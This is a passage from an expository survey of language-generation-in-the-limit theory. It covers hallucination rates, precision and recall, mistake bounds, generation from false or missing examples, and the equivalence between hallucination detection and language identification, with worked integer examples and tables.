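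Good local coverage of some candidates can also limit coverage of others. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection in which a generator that guarantees density v on certain candidates can guarantee at most 1/2 − v on another. If v is 1/8, for example, the limit is 3/8.

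## Errors that continue at a limited rate, and training examples that contain falsehoods

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, the generator may make only finitely many errors, and the adversary may not give false examples. Since 2025, researchers have studied what changes when errors may continue and when examples may be false or missing.

### The hallucination rate

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* defines the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps at which the generator's output is wrong. If W(t) is the number of wrong outputs in the first t steps, the rate is

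lim sup as t → ∞ of W(t)/t.

A generator that errs at every tenth step has an error rate of 1/10. One that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps, and its rate is 0 although the errors never stop. The adversary must show a new string at every step, because otherwise it could inflate the rate by repeating old examples that give the generator no new information.

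Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many errors on any countable collection, so allowing infinitely many errors can make generation newly possible only for uncountable collections. One such collection is built from an infinite tree in which every node has two children. The root holds one string, each of its children holds two, each grandchild holds three, and so on. Each language in the collection consists of all the strings along one infinite path down from the root.

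A simple generator looks at the node that holds the latest example and outputs a string from it that hasn't been shown yet. If there is such a string, the output is right, because K contains either all the strings of a node or none. The generator can therefore err only when the adversary has just shown a node's last remaining string. A path has one node at each level, so using up m nodes takes at least 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2 steps. After 5,050 steps, the generator has made at most 100 errors, or 2%. After 500,500 steps, it has made at most 1,000, or 0.2%, and in the limit its error rate is 0.

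No generator can stop making errors on this collection. The adversary moves down the tree, showing all of a node's strings before it moves to a child. When it shows a node's last string, every remaining string of K lies further down, so the generator has to guess. Its guess lies in the subtree of at most one of the two children, and the adversary moves to the other child. The generator therefore errs at least once for each node the adversary visits.

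### A collection for every rate

A similar tree can force any chosen rate. For a rate of 1/2, each node has five children and holds three fixed strings and eight optional ones. Each candidate contains all three fixed strings and exactly one optional string from every node on its path.

The adversary shows the three fixed strings of a node, then an optional string that the generator has not output, and moves on to a child. After the first and second fixed strings, the generator can output a fixed string that has not yet appeared. After the third, and again after the optional string, it can only guess. The generator makes only four outputs per node, so the adversary can always find an optional string and a child that avoid all four. Two of the four outputs, the guesses, are therefore wrong. No generator can guarantee an error rate below 1/2, and a generator achieves 1/2 by outputting the fixed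 strings whenever it can.

Changing the numbers in the construction gives a collection for every error rate above 0 and up to 1. On the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, an adversary that lists numbers in increasing order and always skips the generator's latest output makes every output wrong. But grammars and programs form countable collections, so this hierarchy does not explain why actual models keep making errors.

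### Wrong steps and false strings

The hallucination rate is the fraction of steps at which a generator's output is false. It can differ from the fraction of distinct outputs that are false, because a generator may repeat a string that the adversary has not shown. Suppose that in every hundred steps a generator outputs the same new correct string 99 times and a new false string once. After 1,000 steps its hallucination rate is 1%, but ten of its twenty distinct outputs are false. Conversely, if K is "all except 5" and a generator outputs 5 at every second step, its rate is 1/2, but it produces only one distinct false string.

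If the generator may not repeat itself, the rate equals the share of false strings among its outputs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* shows that every rate still has its own collection. For 1/4, an example is a variant of the missing-number collection in which the positive integers form blocks of eight and each candidate lacks exactly one number from every block. The generator picks a block from which no number has appeared and outputs its numbers until all eight have appeared. The adversary can show only one number per step, so the generator outputs at least four of the eight, and at most one of those is false.

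The adversary can force this rate by making the generator's first output in each block the missing number, then using up the rest of the block as fast as the generator does. At rare steps, it goes back to show the numbers of K it has skipped.

Permitting errors does not always increase coverage. Suppose the candidates are all the sets of positive integers that contain 2, 4, 8 and every further power of 2. A generator that outputs only these powers never errs, but they make up a vanishing share of most candidates. To prevent wider coverage, the adversary alternates between showing the next power of 2 and the smallest other number that neither player has used. If the generator outputs a number that is not a power of 2 before the adversary has shown it, the adversary never shows it, so the output is wrong. K still contains at least a quarter of the numbers that are not powers of 2. The generator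 therefore covers a vanishing share of K, however many errors it is allowed.

### When rare errors increase coverage

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) describes correctness and coverage as precision and recall. Precision is the share of the generator's outputs that belong to K. Recall is the share of K that the generator ever outputs, which is essentially Kleinberg and Wei's lower density. Both are limits, so a generator that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a precision of 1.

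Allowing errors at a vanishing rate can increase recall if the adversary never shows a large part of K. Suppose K is either the even numbers or all positive integers, and the adversary shows only even numbers. A generator that must eventually stop making errors can output only finitely many odd numbers, because K may be the even numbers. If K is all positive integers, it misses almost every odd number. The adversary can also show half of the even numbers before the generator outputs them, which limits recall to at most 1/4.

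A generator that may make rare errors can output a new odd number at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. If K is all positive integers, the generator eventually outputs every odd number, so its recall is at least 1/2. If K is the even numbers, the odd outputs are errors, but their share of all outputs tends to zero.

The general algorithm of Strauss and colleagues works in the same way. At rare exploratory steps, it outputs the next string from a list of all possible strings that neither player has used. At the other steps, it runs a version of Kleinberg and Wei's algorithm. If the adversary shows a share α of K and errors must stop, the best general guarantee for recall is α/2. With exploratory steps, the guarantee is the larger of 1 − α and α/3. The first term is 1 − α because exploration finds every string in K that the adversary never shows. The second is α/3 instead of α/2 because the adversary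 gets an extra turn whenever the generator explores.

| Share of K that the adversary shows | Guaranteed recall if errors must stop | Guaranteed recall with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 30% |

Exploration gives the better guarantee only when α is below 2/3. If the adversary shows all of K, Kleinberg and Wei's limit of 1/2 still applies.

Recall also doesn't measure how long the generator takes. If it explores at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, its hundredth exploratory output comes at step 2¹⁰⁰. If it explored at steps 4, 9, 16 and so on, that output would come at step 10,201, and the share of errors would still tend to zero.

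Precision and recall can both reach 1 if some fixed share of the outputs, however small, may repeat strings the adversary has already shown. Exploration can then recover those strings too. Strauss and colleagues allow this repetition because a model sometimes has to repeat its training text, for example when it quotes a source.

### How many errors before the generator settles

Guarantees about when the last error occurs say little about how many errors come before it. In Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, the aim is to limit that number. Their generator gives every candidate a weight, initially 1, and follows three rules:

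1. It outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the largest total weight.
2. When the next example appears, it drops every candidate that lacks the example.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that lacks the generator's own last output.

The languages A, B and C from the earlier example all contain 1 to 10. Above 10, A has the even numbers, B the odd ones and C both. The generator outputs numbers up to 10 while any remain unseen, since all three candidates contain them. Once the adversary has shown all ten, the generator has to output a larger number, and each of those belongs to only two candidates. If it outputs 12 and the adversary then shows 11, the generator drops A and doubles the weight of B. From then on it outputs odd numbers, which belong to both B and C, so it makes at most one error.

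In general, a collection of N candidates leads to at most log₂ N errors. The total weight never rises, because the string that the adversary shows was also available to the generator. The candidates that contain the generator's output therefore weigh at least as much as those that contain the example. It follows that dropping candidates removes at least as much weight as doubling adds. The total starts at N, and every error doubles the weight of K, so after M errors

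2ᴹ ≤ N.

For three ten-state automata, the general guarantee from Arenas and colleagues requires 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, whereas this generator makes at most one error. It also keeps the best possible guarantee on when the last error occurs, because a string that belongs to every remaining candidate always has the largest weight. For every N, some collection of N languages forces log₂ N errors, rounded down, because the adversary can always choose an example that eliminates whichever half of the candidates the generator's output would fit.

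On an infinite list of candidates, a version of the method makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 errors when K is at position i, which means at most 30 errors for position 1,000. This version gives candidate i a starting weight of 1/i² and doubles the number of candidates it considers at each new step.

On some lists, a generator cannot keep its errors this low and also stop erring about as early as Charikar and Pabbaraju's generator, which guarantees, for each target, a number of examples after which it never errs. Any generator that matches this guarantee up to a constant factor on those lists must make at least i − 1 errors on candidate i, or 999 for candidate 1,000. The adversary repeatedly reaches a point where the examples fit candidate k and every later candidate, but no unseen string belongs both to candidate k and to a later one. If the generator stays with candidate k, it errs whenever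 K comes later on the list, and if it moves on when K is candidate k, it errs later than the guarantee allows.

### A finite number of false or missing examples

The generators described so far drop a candidate once an example contradicts it, so a single false example can make them drop K forever. False or missing examples can also make it impossible to tell which candidate is K. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) considers two candidates, the positive integers except 1 and the positive integers except 2. Whichever one is K, the adversary gives one false example if it shows every positive integer, and leaves out one true example if it shows only the integers from 3 up.

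No learner can identify K in these cases, although every finite collection can be identified from clean examples. Generation remains easy, because any unseen number above 2 is correct, but a generator that had to name a candidate contained in K would fail.

When the amount of corruption is finite, Mehrotra and colleagues add to the list of candidates every language that differs from a candidate by finitely many strings. The enlarged list is still countable, and it contains K′, the language the adversary is actually enumerating, which is K with the false strings added and the missing strings removed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm therefore eventually outputs only new strings of K′. Once all the false strings have appeared among the examples, they are no longer new, so the algorithm's outputs also belong to K. For the missing-number collection, the enlarged list contains every set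 that lacks only finitely many positive integers.

False examples do more damage to guarantees based on a fixed number of examples. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) divides the possible strings into infinitely many infinite columns. Each candidate language is a selection of whole columns. If all examples are true, the generator needs only one, because it can keep producing strings from that example's column.

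Now suppose that one example may be false, and the adversary shows one string from each of a thousand columns. Whichever column the generator continues, the adversary can leave that column out of K and treat its example as the false one. This works for any number of columns, so no fixed number of examples is enough. Li and Zhang prove that letting the number depend on K doesn't help either. A generator can still succeed in the limit by waiting for two examples from the same column.

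If a fixed number of examples is enough when one may be false, then a fixed number is also enough when more may be false. Specifically, if n examples are enough with one false example, n² are enough with two. So if 11 examples are enough with one false example, 121 are enough with two, and squaring again gives 14,641 with three. Li and Zhang contrast this result with a theorem of Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang about generation in the limit, which does not require a fixed number of examples to be enough. The theorem shows that for every i, some collection allows generation in the limit with i false examples but not with i + 1. Those collections are uncountable, because generation in the limit from countable collections is possible with any finite number of false examples.

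### Infinitely many false examples

With infinitely many false examples, the enlarged list would have to include versions of each candidate that differ from it by infinitely many strings, which would make the list uncountable. Mehrotra and colleagues use another method to show that generation is still possible for every countable collection if the share of false examples tends to zero. This holds even if the adversary also leaves out any part of K, as long as infinitely many strings from K appear.

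The method ranks the candidates instead of dropping them. Each candidate has a small threshold, for example 1/4 for the first, 1/8 for the second and 1/16 for the third. A candidate moves down the ranking whenever the share of examples outside it exceeds its threshold. The generator intersects the candidates in ranked order, stopping before the first one that would make the intersection finite.

K moves down the ranking only finitely many times, because the share of examples outside it tends to zero. After some step, the candidates ranked above K no longer change, and each contains all but a small share of the examples. The thresholds add up to at most 1/2, so at least about half of the examples lie in K and in every candidate above it, and their intersection is therefore infinite. Because the generator includes K in the intersection, its outputs are correct.

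If a constant share of the examples is false, it can be impossible for a generator to eventually stop making errors. Suppose that up to 10% may be false, and consider eleven candidate languages, each containing all positive integers except those with one particular remainder on division by 11. The adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each candidate, about one example in eleven is false, so all eleven remain possible. Every output lies outside one of them, so at least one candidate must exclude infinitely many outputs, and the adversary can choose it as the true language K. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that for every constant share c above zero, some finite collection of languages fails in this way, but no collection of at most 1/c languages does.

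The generator can still limit its error rate on the eleven candidates. If it cycles through the remainders, one output in eleven is wrong, whichever candidate is K. Kleinberg and colleagues give a general bound for a generator that reduces the weight of a contradicted candidate instead of dropping it. With N candidates and F false examples so far, it has made at most

(1 + 2γ)F + (log₂ N)/γ

errors, where γ is a constant of at most 3/4 that one chooses in advance. For 1,024 candidates, 20 false examples and γ = 1/2, this is 60 errors. If γ is small, the long-run error rate is at most slightly higher than the share of false examples.

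### Why coverage is more fragile

Generators that must also cover a positive share of K tolerate less corruption. The table shows what is possible for every countable collection. Coverage is measured by everything the generator outputs during the game.

| Corruption of the examples | Correct generation | Correct generation that covers a positive share of K |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many false or missing | yes | yes, with the same guarantee as for clean examples |
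| Infinitely many false, but their share tends to zero | yes | no |
| A constant share false | no | no |

Two candidates for K are enough to show why coverage fails in the second row. Let them be the positive integers and the primes, which make up a vanishing share of the positive integers. The adversary shows a new non-prime at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a new prime at all remaining steps, so that every positive integer eventually appears. This is an enumeration of the positive integers with no false examples, and also an enumeration of the primes with a vanishing share of false examples. Because K may be the primes, the generator can output only finitely many non-primes. Its coverage is therefore zero if K is the positive integers.

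Allowing even finitely many false examples can make coverage fall towards zero again and again, if coverage is measured by what the generator could output if training stopped at a given step. The adversary shows primes until the generator proposes almost nothing else. The generator must eventually do this, because K may be the primes, and any non-primes shown so far may be false examples. The adversary then shows one non-prime and returns to primes. If this continues forever, K is all positive integers, but the generator's coverage keeps falling back towards zero. If no examples could be false, the first non-prime would have ruled out the primes.

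Mehrotra and colleagues restore coverage by restricting the order of the examples. They fix an ordering of all strings and a constant M. From some step on, any true example shown at step n must be among the first Mn strings of K. Every countable collection of languages then has a generator that covers a share of K arbitrarily close to 1/(2M), even if some examples are false, as long as their share tends to zero, and any number of K's strings are never shown. For M = 2, that share is just under 1/4.

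The restriction rules out the adversary's strategy with the primes. If K were all positive integers, an adversary that showed mostly primes would soon be too far ahead in the ordering, because the ratio of the n-th prime to n grows without limit. The 10,000th prime, for example, is 104,729. Mehrotra and colleagues compare the restriction to curriculum learning, in which developers train a model on easier material first, and suggest that such an order may be crucial for learning from text scraped from the web. They prove that it would be enough in the game, but they do not test whether actual training text follows such an order.

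## April 2025: detecting hallucination is as hard as identifying the language

For every countable collection of infinite languages, a generator that sees only correct examples can eventually stop making errors. But most people who rely on a language model did not build it, and they need a way to check it. In April 2025, Karbasi and colleagues asked whether an algorithm that learns from correct examples can detect whether another system hallucinates. They proved that this is as hard as identification, because a countable collection has a detector that succeeds in the limit if and only if some learner can identify the collection.

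### The detection game

Before the game starts, the adversary chooses a target K, an enumeration of K, and also G, the set of strings the system under test can output. G can be any set of strings and does not change during the game.

At each step, the detector receives the next example, makes finitely many membership queries about the candidates and G, and gives a verdict. From some step on, every verdict must be "hallucinates" if G contains any string outside K, and "does not hallucinate" otherwise. A candidate language may be finite here, because the detector does not have to produce new strings.

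The game assumes that queries about G always get a correct answer. Kalavasis and colleagues call answering these queries the membership oracle problem, and a program can solve it for models that choose one token at a time. A model that can output every string hallucinates unless every string is true, so asking whether it hallucinates is uninteresting. The question is less trivial for a system that excludes some strings, for example by never choosing a token whose probability is below a cut-off.

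### From an identifier to a detector

Suppose some learner identifies the collection. The detector passes each example to this learner and treats the learner's current guess, L, as if it were K. It puts all possible strings in a fixed order, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. At step t, it checks whether any of the first t strings is in G but not in L. It outputs "hallucinates" if there is such a string and "does not hallucinate" otherwise.

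After some step t*, the guess L is always K. If G lies inside K, the detector then finds no string of G outside L, so its answers stay correct. If G contains strings outside K, let xᵢ be the first of them. The detector tests xᵢ at every step from i on, so its answers are correct once t has passed both t* and i.

The wait for xᵢ can be very long. If the strings are made of two letters and listed in order of length, more than 10³⁰ of them come before the first string of 100 letters. Even if the detector has guessed K correctly, it would report no hallucination for at least that many steps when the system's shortest false output has 100 letters.

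### From a detector to an identifier

Conversely, if a detector works on the collection, a learner can use it to identify K by treating each candidate language as if it were the output set of some system, so detection is at least as hard as identification.

At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates and keeps those consistent with the examples so far. For each of these, it runs a separate copy of the detector on the same examples, with that candidate as G. The learner can answer any query the copy makes about G by making a membership query about that candidate. It then guesses the first consistent candidate that gets the verdict "does not hallucinate". If there is none, it may guess anything.

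Let z be the first position of K on the list. K is always consistent, and from some point on the detector always classifies it as free of hallucination, because a system that outputs K produces only strings in K. If an earlier candidate lacks some string of K, the adversary eventually shows that string, and the candidate is no longer consistent. If an earlier candidate contains all of K, it must also contain strings outside K, so a system with these outputs would hallucinate, and from some point on the detector always classifies it as hallucinating. There are only z − 1 earlier candidates, so after finitely many steps the learner has ruled them all out and guesses z forever.

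Neither test is enough on its own. Suppose K is the set of even numbers and the list begins with the four candidates in the table, which also shows the eventual result of each test.

| Candidate | Consistent with the examples? | Verdict with this candidate as G |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 4 | no | does not hallucinate |
| All positive integers | yes | hallucinates |
| Multiples of 3 | no | hallucinates |
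| Even numbers | yes | does not hallucinate |

A learner that checked only consistency would never rule out "all positive integers", which contains every example the adversary could show. The detector alone isn't enough either, because it would accept a system that outputs only multiples of 4, which are all even. Consistency eliminates the candidates that lack part of K, and the detector eliminates those that contain something outside it, so only K passes both tests.

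The learner needs few queries beyond those the detector makes. Checking consistency at step t takes 2t − 1 new membership queries, because the learner checks whether the new example belongs to each of the t candidates and whether the newly added candidate contains each of the t − 1 earlier examples.

The proof needs the detector to be correct only on candidates that contain K. Detection would therefore be no easier if the adversary had to choose G from the list of candidates. It would also be no easier if the system were known to be able to produce every true statement and the detector only had to determine whether it can also produce a false one.

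### Why no detector works on the missing-number collection

The missing-number collection has no detector, because the conversion would turn one into a learner that identifies the collection, which is impossible. The adversary can also defeat any detector directly. Let G be the set of all positive integers. The right verdict is "does not hallucinate" if K is "all numbers", and "hallucinates" if K lacks a number.

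The adversary uses the strategy that defeats every identifier, but it waits until the detector answers "hallucinates" before it shows the number it is holding back. If at some stage the detector never gives this answer, K lacks that number and the detector is wrong forever. If the detector gives this answer at every stage, K is "all numbers", and the detector has wrongly answered "hallucinates" infinitely often.

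Knowing from the start that G contains every number would not help the detector, because the uncertainty is about K. The adversary's strategy also works for smaller output sets, as long as they are infinite. If G is the set of even numbers, for example, the adversary holds back only even numbers.

Yet generating from this collection is easy, since a learner can always output one more than the largest number shown. Although checking an answer is often easier than finding one, generation is easier here because the generator chooses which strings to output, and after a few errors its outputs are all larger than the missing number. The detector has to judge a set that someone else chose, so it can't avoid the doubtful strings in that set.

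Because of the theorem, the other results on identification also apply to detection. By Gold's theorem, no detector works on the regular or the context-free languages if it receives only correct examples. The pattern languages do have a detector, because a learner can identify them.

### The multiples do have a detector

Karbasi and colleagues introduce their game with the collection in which Lᵢ is the set of positive multiples of i. In their example, K is the set of even numbers, so a system that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, and one that outputs the multiples of 3 does. They then write that, by their theorem and Angluin's, no detector exists for this collection.

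This is a mistake. Each Lᵢ has the tell-tale {i}, and a learner can identify K from the greatest common divisor of the examples, so their theorem implies that a detector does exist. The claim is still in the version of the paper that thanks Evgenios Kornaropoulos for helping to correct an error in another proof.

Converting the identifier into a detector gives the method. At step t, the detector computes the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. It outputs "hallucinates" if G contains a number from 1 to t that is not a multiple of this divisor. The table shows the method applied to both systems when the adversary begins with multiples of 12.

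| Step | Number shown | Greatest common divisor | Verdict if G is the multiples of 4 | Verdict if G is the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | does not hallucinate (right) | does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | does not hallucinate (right) | does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | does not hallucinate (right) | hallucinates (right) |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | hallucinates (wrong) | hallucinates (right) |
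| 5 | 18 | 6 | hallucinates (wrong) | hallucinates (right) |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | does not hallucinate (right) | hallucinates (right) |

At steps 1 and 2, the detector has not yet tested the number 3. At steps 4 and 5, it has tested 4, but its guess for K is too small to contain 4, so it raises a false alarm. From step 6 on, its guess is the even numbers, and both verdicts stay correct.

Karbasi and colleagues later use the same collection to make the narrower, correct point that a learner that only discards inconsistent candidates may never reach K. That method can fail here, but taking the greatest common divisor still identifies K.

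Their statement of Angluin's theorem is also too loose. They write that a collection is identifiable exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale, but *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that a learner that is a program also needs a way to obtain the tell-tales. This does not affect the equivalence between detection and identification. Each conversion is a simple program that runs the other algorithm and makes queries, so a collection has a computable detector exactly when it has a computable identifier. The multiples have both, since a program can print the tell-tale {i}.

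### One false string among infinitely many

The verdict does not distinguish rare falsehoods from frequent ones. If K is every number except 5, a system that can output every number gets the same verdict as one that can output only 5.

Karbasi and colleagues propose an easier task for future work, in which the detector only has to determine whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold c. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* similarly relaxes the generator's task by allowing some errors but limiting how often they occur. On the missing-number collection, the easier detection task is trivial for every infinite G. At most one number in G is false, so the hallucinations have density zero and the detector can always answer that the density is below the threshold.

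Detection remains impossible for other collections, even with a threshold. One such collection consists of the set of all numbers and the sets Bₖ, where Bₖ contains the numbers from 1 to k and all multiples of 2ᵏ. Let G again be the set of all numbers, and let c be 1/4. Nothing in G is false if K is the set of all numbers, but at least half of G is false if K is one of the sets Bₖ.

The adversary first lists B₁, which consists of 1 and the even numbers, until the detector answers that the density is above 1/4. Suppose the largest number shown by then is 6. The adversary fills in 3 and 5, then lists B₆, which contains everything shown so far. Each time the detector gives the same answer again, the adversary fills in all the gaps below the largest number shown and moves to a sparser set. If the detector ever stops giving this answer, K is the current Bₖ and the detector is wrong. If it gives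 the answer at every stage, the adversary shows every number, and the detector is wrong infinitely often about a system that never hallucinates. Raising the threshold to 90% would not help, because the adversary could start with B₄, which lacks almost 94% of the numbers.

### Finite output sets

The impossibility also requires G to be infinite. For any finite G, the detector can answer "hallucinates" until every string of G has appeared among the examples, and "does not hallucinate" from then on. If G lies inside K, all its strings appear by some finite step. If G contains a string outside K, that string never appears, so the detector keeps answering "hallucinates".

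For example, let G be {2, 4, 5}. If K is "all numbers", the verdict changes to "does not hallucinate" once the adversary has shown 2, 4 and 5. If K is "all except 5", the verdict never changes.

At step t, the detector can look for strings of G among the first t possible strings and check whether all those it finds have appeared as examples, so it doesn't need a list of the strings in G. If G is finite, the detector eventually finds all its strings as t grows, even without knowing how many there are. The method also needs no list of candidates, so it works on every collection, countable or not.

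On an infinite G, this method can raise false alarms forever about a system that never hallucinates. A small change makes these alarms intermittent. At step t, the detector checks the first t possible strings in order, stopping if it finds one that belongs to G but has not appeared as an example. It answers "does not hallucinate" if it got further than at any earlier step, and "hallucinates" otherwise. A system that never hallucinates then gets the answer "does not hallucinate" infinitely many times, while a system that does hallucinate gets it only finitely many times. However, an observer cannot tell whether the latest "does not hallucinate" is the last one.

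Real models stop after some maximum number of tokens, so their output sets are finite and the impossibility theorem does not strictly apply to them. This helps little in practice, because the method for finite sets accepts a model only after everything the model could output has appeared among the examples. It would therefore reject any model that can write something not in the examples, no matter how accurate the model is.

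### Judging one statement at a time

Detectors in use judge particular outputs, not everything a system could produce. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of detection methods, describes a detector as a function of an input, an output and the available evidence. Some detectors ask a language model to judge the output, some split the output into claims and verify each one, and some sample several answers and check whether they agree. According to *Mycelium*, agreement is only an indirect sign that the facts support an answer.

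In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) treat detection as classifying a single sentence as true or false. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, detected 58.2% of its own hallucinations when it reasoned in steps before answering, and 21.9% when it did not.

Karbasi's game is trivial for a single statement, because G then contains only one string. The detector can call the statement false until it appears among the examples. This strategy is correct in the limit but useless in practice, because a detector has to judge statements that are not in its training text.

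In a more demanding version, the detector must classify all possible strings at every step and, from some step on, make no mistakes. This is also as hard as identification. A learner could find K by comparing the classification with the candidate languages, just as it can with the output set of a generator that has exact breadth. Conversely, a learner that has identified K can classify every string with membership queries.

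The two versions differ in whether one step T has to work for all strings. On the missing-number collection, suppose the detector calls every number true except the smallest one not yet shown. If K is "all except 5", then from some step on it classifies every number correctly. If K is "all numbers", it is wrong about exactly one number at every step, but it misclassifies each number for only a finite time. The impossibility theorem rules out a perfect detector for this collection but allows one that makes a single error among infinitely many statements, so it implies no upper limit on detection rates such as those that Kadotani and colleagues measured.

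### Random examples, prompts and unlimited time

The negative result also holds when the examples are drawn at random instead of ordered by an adversary, because the conversion from detector to identifier still works. If a detector were eventually right with probability one for every target K, output set and distribution over the strings of K, the learner built from it would identify every target with probability one. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no learner can do this from random examples when the collection is not identifiable.

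As with identification, some knowledge of the distribution would help. Suppose it is known that 1 makes up a tenth of the examples whenever it belongs to K. If 1 did belong to K, the chance of not seeing it in 200 independent examples would be less than one in a billion, so its absence would be strong evidence that it is outside K. Someone testing a real model may have rough knowledge of this kind, at least about common facts.

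The game has no prompts, but a single string can contain both a prompt and an answer. K is then the set of all correct pairs, and G is the set of pairs that the model can produce. Both conversions still work because they do not depend on what the strings mean. The model hallucinates if it can give a wrong answer to even one prompt. If prompts can be arbitrarily long, G is infinite even for a model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt, so the method for finite output sets does not apply.

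The detector may also use unlimited time and any architecture. Karbasi and colleagues point out that better hardware or a better design therefore could not overcome the negative result. Even where a detector exists, its answers may never become certain. In the example of the multiples, a number that seems to be outside K may turn out to belong to it as long as the greatest common divisor is above 1, and no finite series of tests can show that an infinite G contains nothing outside K.

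## Which labels a hallucination detector needs, in theory and in practice

No detector succeeds from correct examples alone on collections that no learner can identify. Karbasi and colleagues also prove that every countable collection has a detector if the adversary presents a labelled enumeration, which marks every possible string as in K or not in K.

Whenever the adversary labels a string "not in K", the detector queries whether that string belongs to G, the set of strings the system under test can output. It answers "does not hallucinate" until it finds such a string in G, and "hallucinates" from then on.

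If G lies inside K, no string with a negative label belongs to G, so the detector is right from the first step. If G contains a string outside K, the adversary must show that string with its negative label at some finite step, and the detector is right from then on.

Suppose K is "all except 5". The table compares a system that outputs the even numbers with one that outputs the odd numbers.

| Step | Number and label | Verdict if G is the even numbers | Verdict if G is the odd numbers |
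|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, in K | does not hallucinate (right) | does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 2 | 1, in K | does not hallucinate (right) | does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 3 | 4, in K | does not hallucinate (right) | does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 4 | 5, not in K | does not hallucinate (right) | hallucinates (right) |
| 5 | 3, in K | does not hallucinate (right) | hallucinates (right) |

This detector answers "does not hallucinate" until it finds a false string that the system can output, and then permanently answers "hallucinates". It therefore changes its answer at most once and never raises a false alarm, unlike the detector for the multiples.

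A detector that also uses the list of candidates can sometimes reach either verdict with certainty. In the missing-number collection, the label "5, not in K" leaves only one candidate, so the detector can check whether 5 belongs to G and stop. But if K is "all numbers", there are no negative labels, so the detector can never rule out hallucination with certainty in a system that can output every number.

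### How many labels, and how reliable

The basic method doesn't use the positive labels or the list of candidates, so it works on every collection, countable or not. With labels, detection can even be easier than generation. For example, on the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, the adversary can defeat every generator by giving a negative label to each unlabeled number the generator outputs. It keeps K infinite by regularly giving a positive label to a number larger than any output so far. A detector still succeeds on this collection, because G is fixed before the game starts and any false string in G eventually gets a negative label.

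One false string from G is enough for the proof, so someone checking a single system could label only the strings it can output.

However, the theorem does not limit how long the detector must wait for that label. Suppose G contains every positive integer and the first million labels are all positive. K may be "all numbers", or it may lack a number that the adversary has not yet labelled. No fixed number of labels is enough to tell which. If K does lack a number, the detector needs only one negative label to find out, but it must be the label on that number.

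Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector needs, and whether detection remains possible when some labels are wrong. In their game, a single wrong label can make detection impossible. Suppose there are two candidates for K, "all numbers" and "all except 5", and G contains every number. The adversary labels 5 negative and every other number positive. These labels are all correct if K is "all except 5", and only the label on 5 is wrong if K is "all numbers". The detector receives the same labels in both cases, but G hallucinates only if K is "all except 5". Several independent judgments of each string could solve this problem if most of them were right.

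### Whether the labels must come from experts

Karbasi and colleagues interpret their two theorems as showing that expert feedback is "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection. They also think the theorems support reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones people prefer.

The theorems show that negative labels are sufficient for every collection, but identifiable collections such as the multiples do not need them. On other collections, a detector needs more information than positive examples, but that information need not be negative labels. For instance, the colouring schemes of Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju make every countable collection identifiable from positive examples, so a detector can use them instead of negative labels.

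The proof also does not depend on who or what provides the labels, as long as they are correct and eventually arrive. A calculator could label sums, and a proof checker could label formal proofs.

The connection with reinforcement learning from human feedback is weaker still. A rater who prefers one answer to another has not labelled either as false. If someone was born on 1 March and a model gives 4 May in one answer and 9 June in another, ranking the two answers does not reveal that both are wrong. Training on preferences also changes what the model outputs, whereas G stays fixed in the detection game. Raters judge only finitely many answers, so nothing guarantees that every false string will get a label.

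The theorems do support the more general claim that some things can be achieved with information about what is false but not with correct text alone. They do not address whether preference training provides enough of this information.

### Asking about K directly

In a labelled enumeration, the adversary decides when each label arrives. Charikar and Pabbaraju study a game with what they call feedback, in which the learner may choose one string at each step and ask whether it belongs to K. This differs from an ordinary membership query, which asks whether a string belongs to a known candidate language.

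A single question about K can help more than any fixed number of examples. In an example from Charikar and Pabbaraju, the positive integers are divided into blocks of increasing size, such as {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. Each candidate consists of one block and either all the even negative integers or all the odd ones. The adversary can show a whole block of a thousand numbers without revealing which negative integers belong to K, so no fixed number of examples is enough for correct generation. A generator that asks whether −2 belongs to K can immediately output negative integers that are in K.

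*Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2025) shows that this advantage disappears if the generator only has to succeed in the limit and the number of questions has a fixed bound. If a generator can succeed on a collection with at most i questions, then some generator can succeed on it without asking any.

At every step, the second generator reruns the first from the beginning and answers each of its queries "yes" if the string has appeared in the examples and "no" if it has not. If a string appears after a wrong "no", the next rerun answers "yes".

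The corrections must eventually end, even though each one can change the first generator's later questions. The possible sequences of answers form a binary tree of depth i, and each change moves forward through the tree in a fixed order. With three questions, the tree has 15 nodes, so there can be at most 14 changes. After the last one, every answer must be right, because a string of K that had received a "no" would eventually appear and cause another change. From then on, the imitation gives the same outputs as the original.

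This argument doesn't depend on the outputs being strings, so it also applies to verdicts. A detector that may ask for the labels of a thousand strings of its choice can succeed only on collections where a detector without labels also succeeds. On the missing-number collection, no number of labels fixed in advance is enough, which partly answers the question of how many a detector needs.

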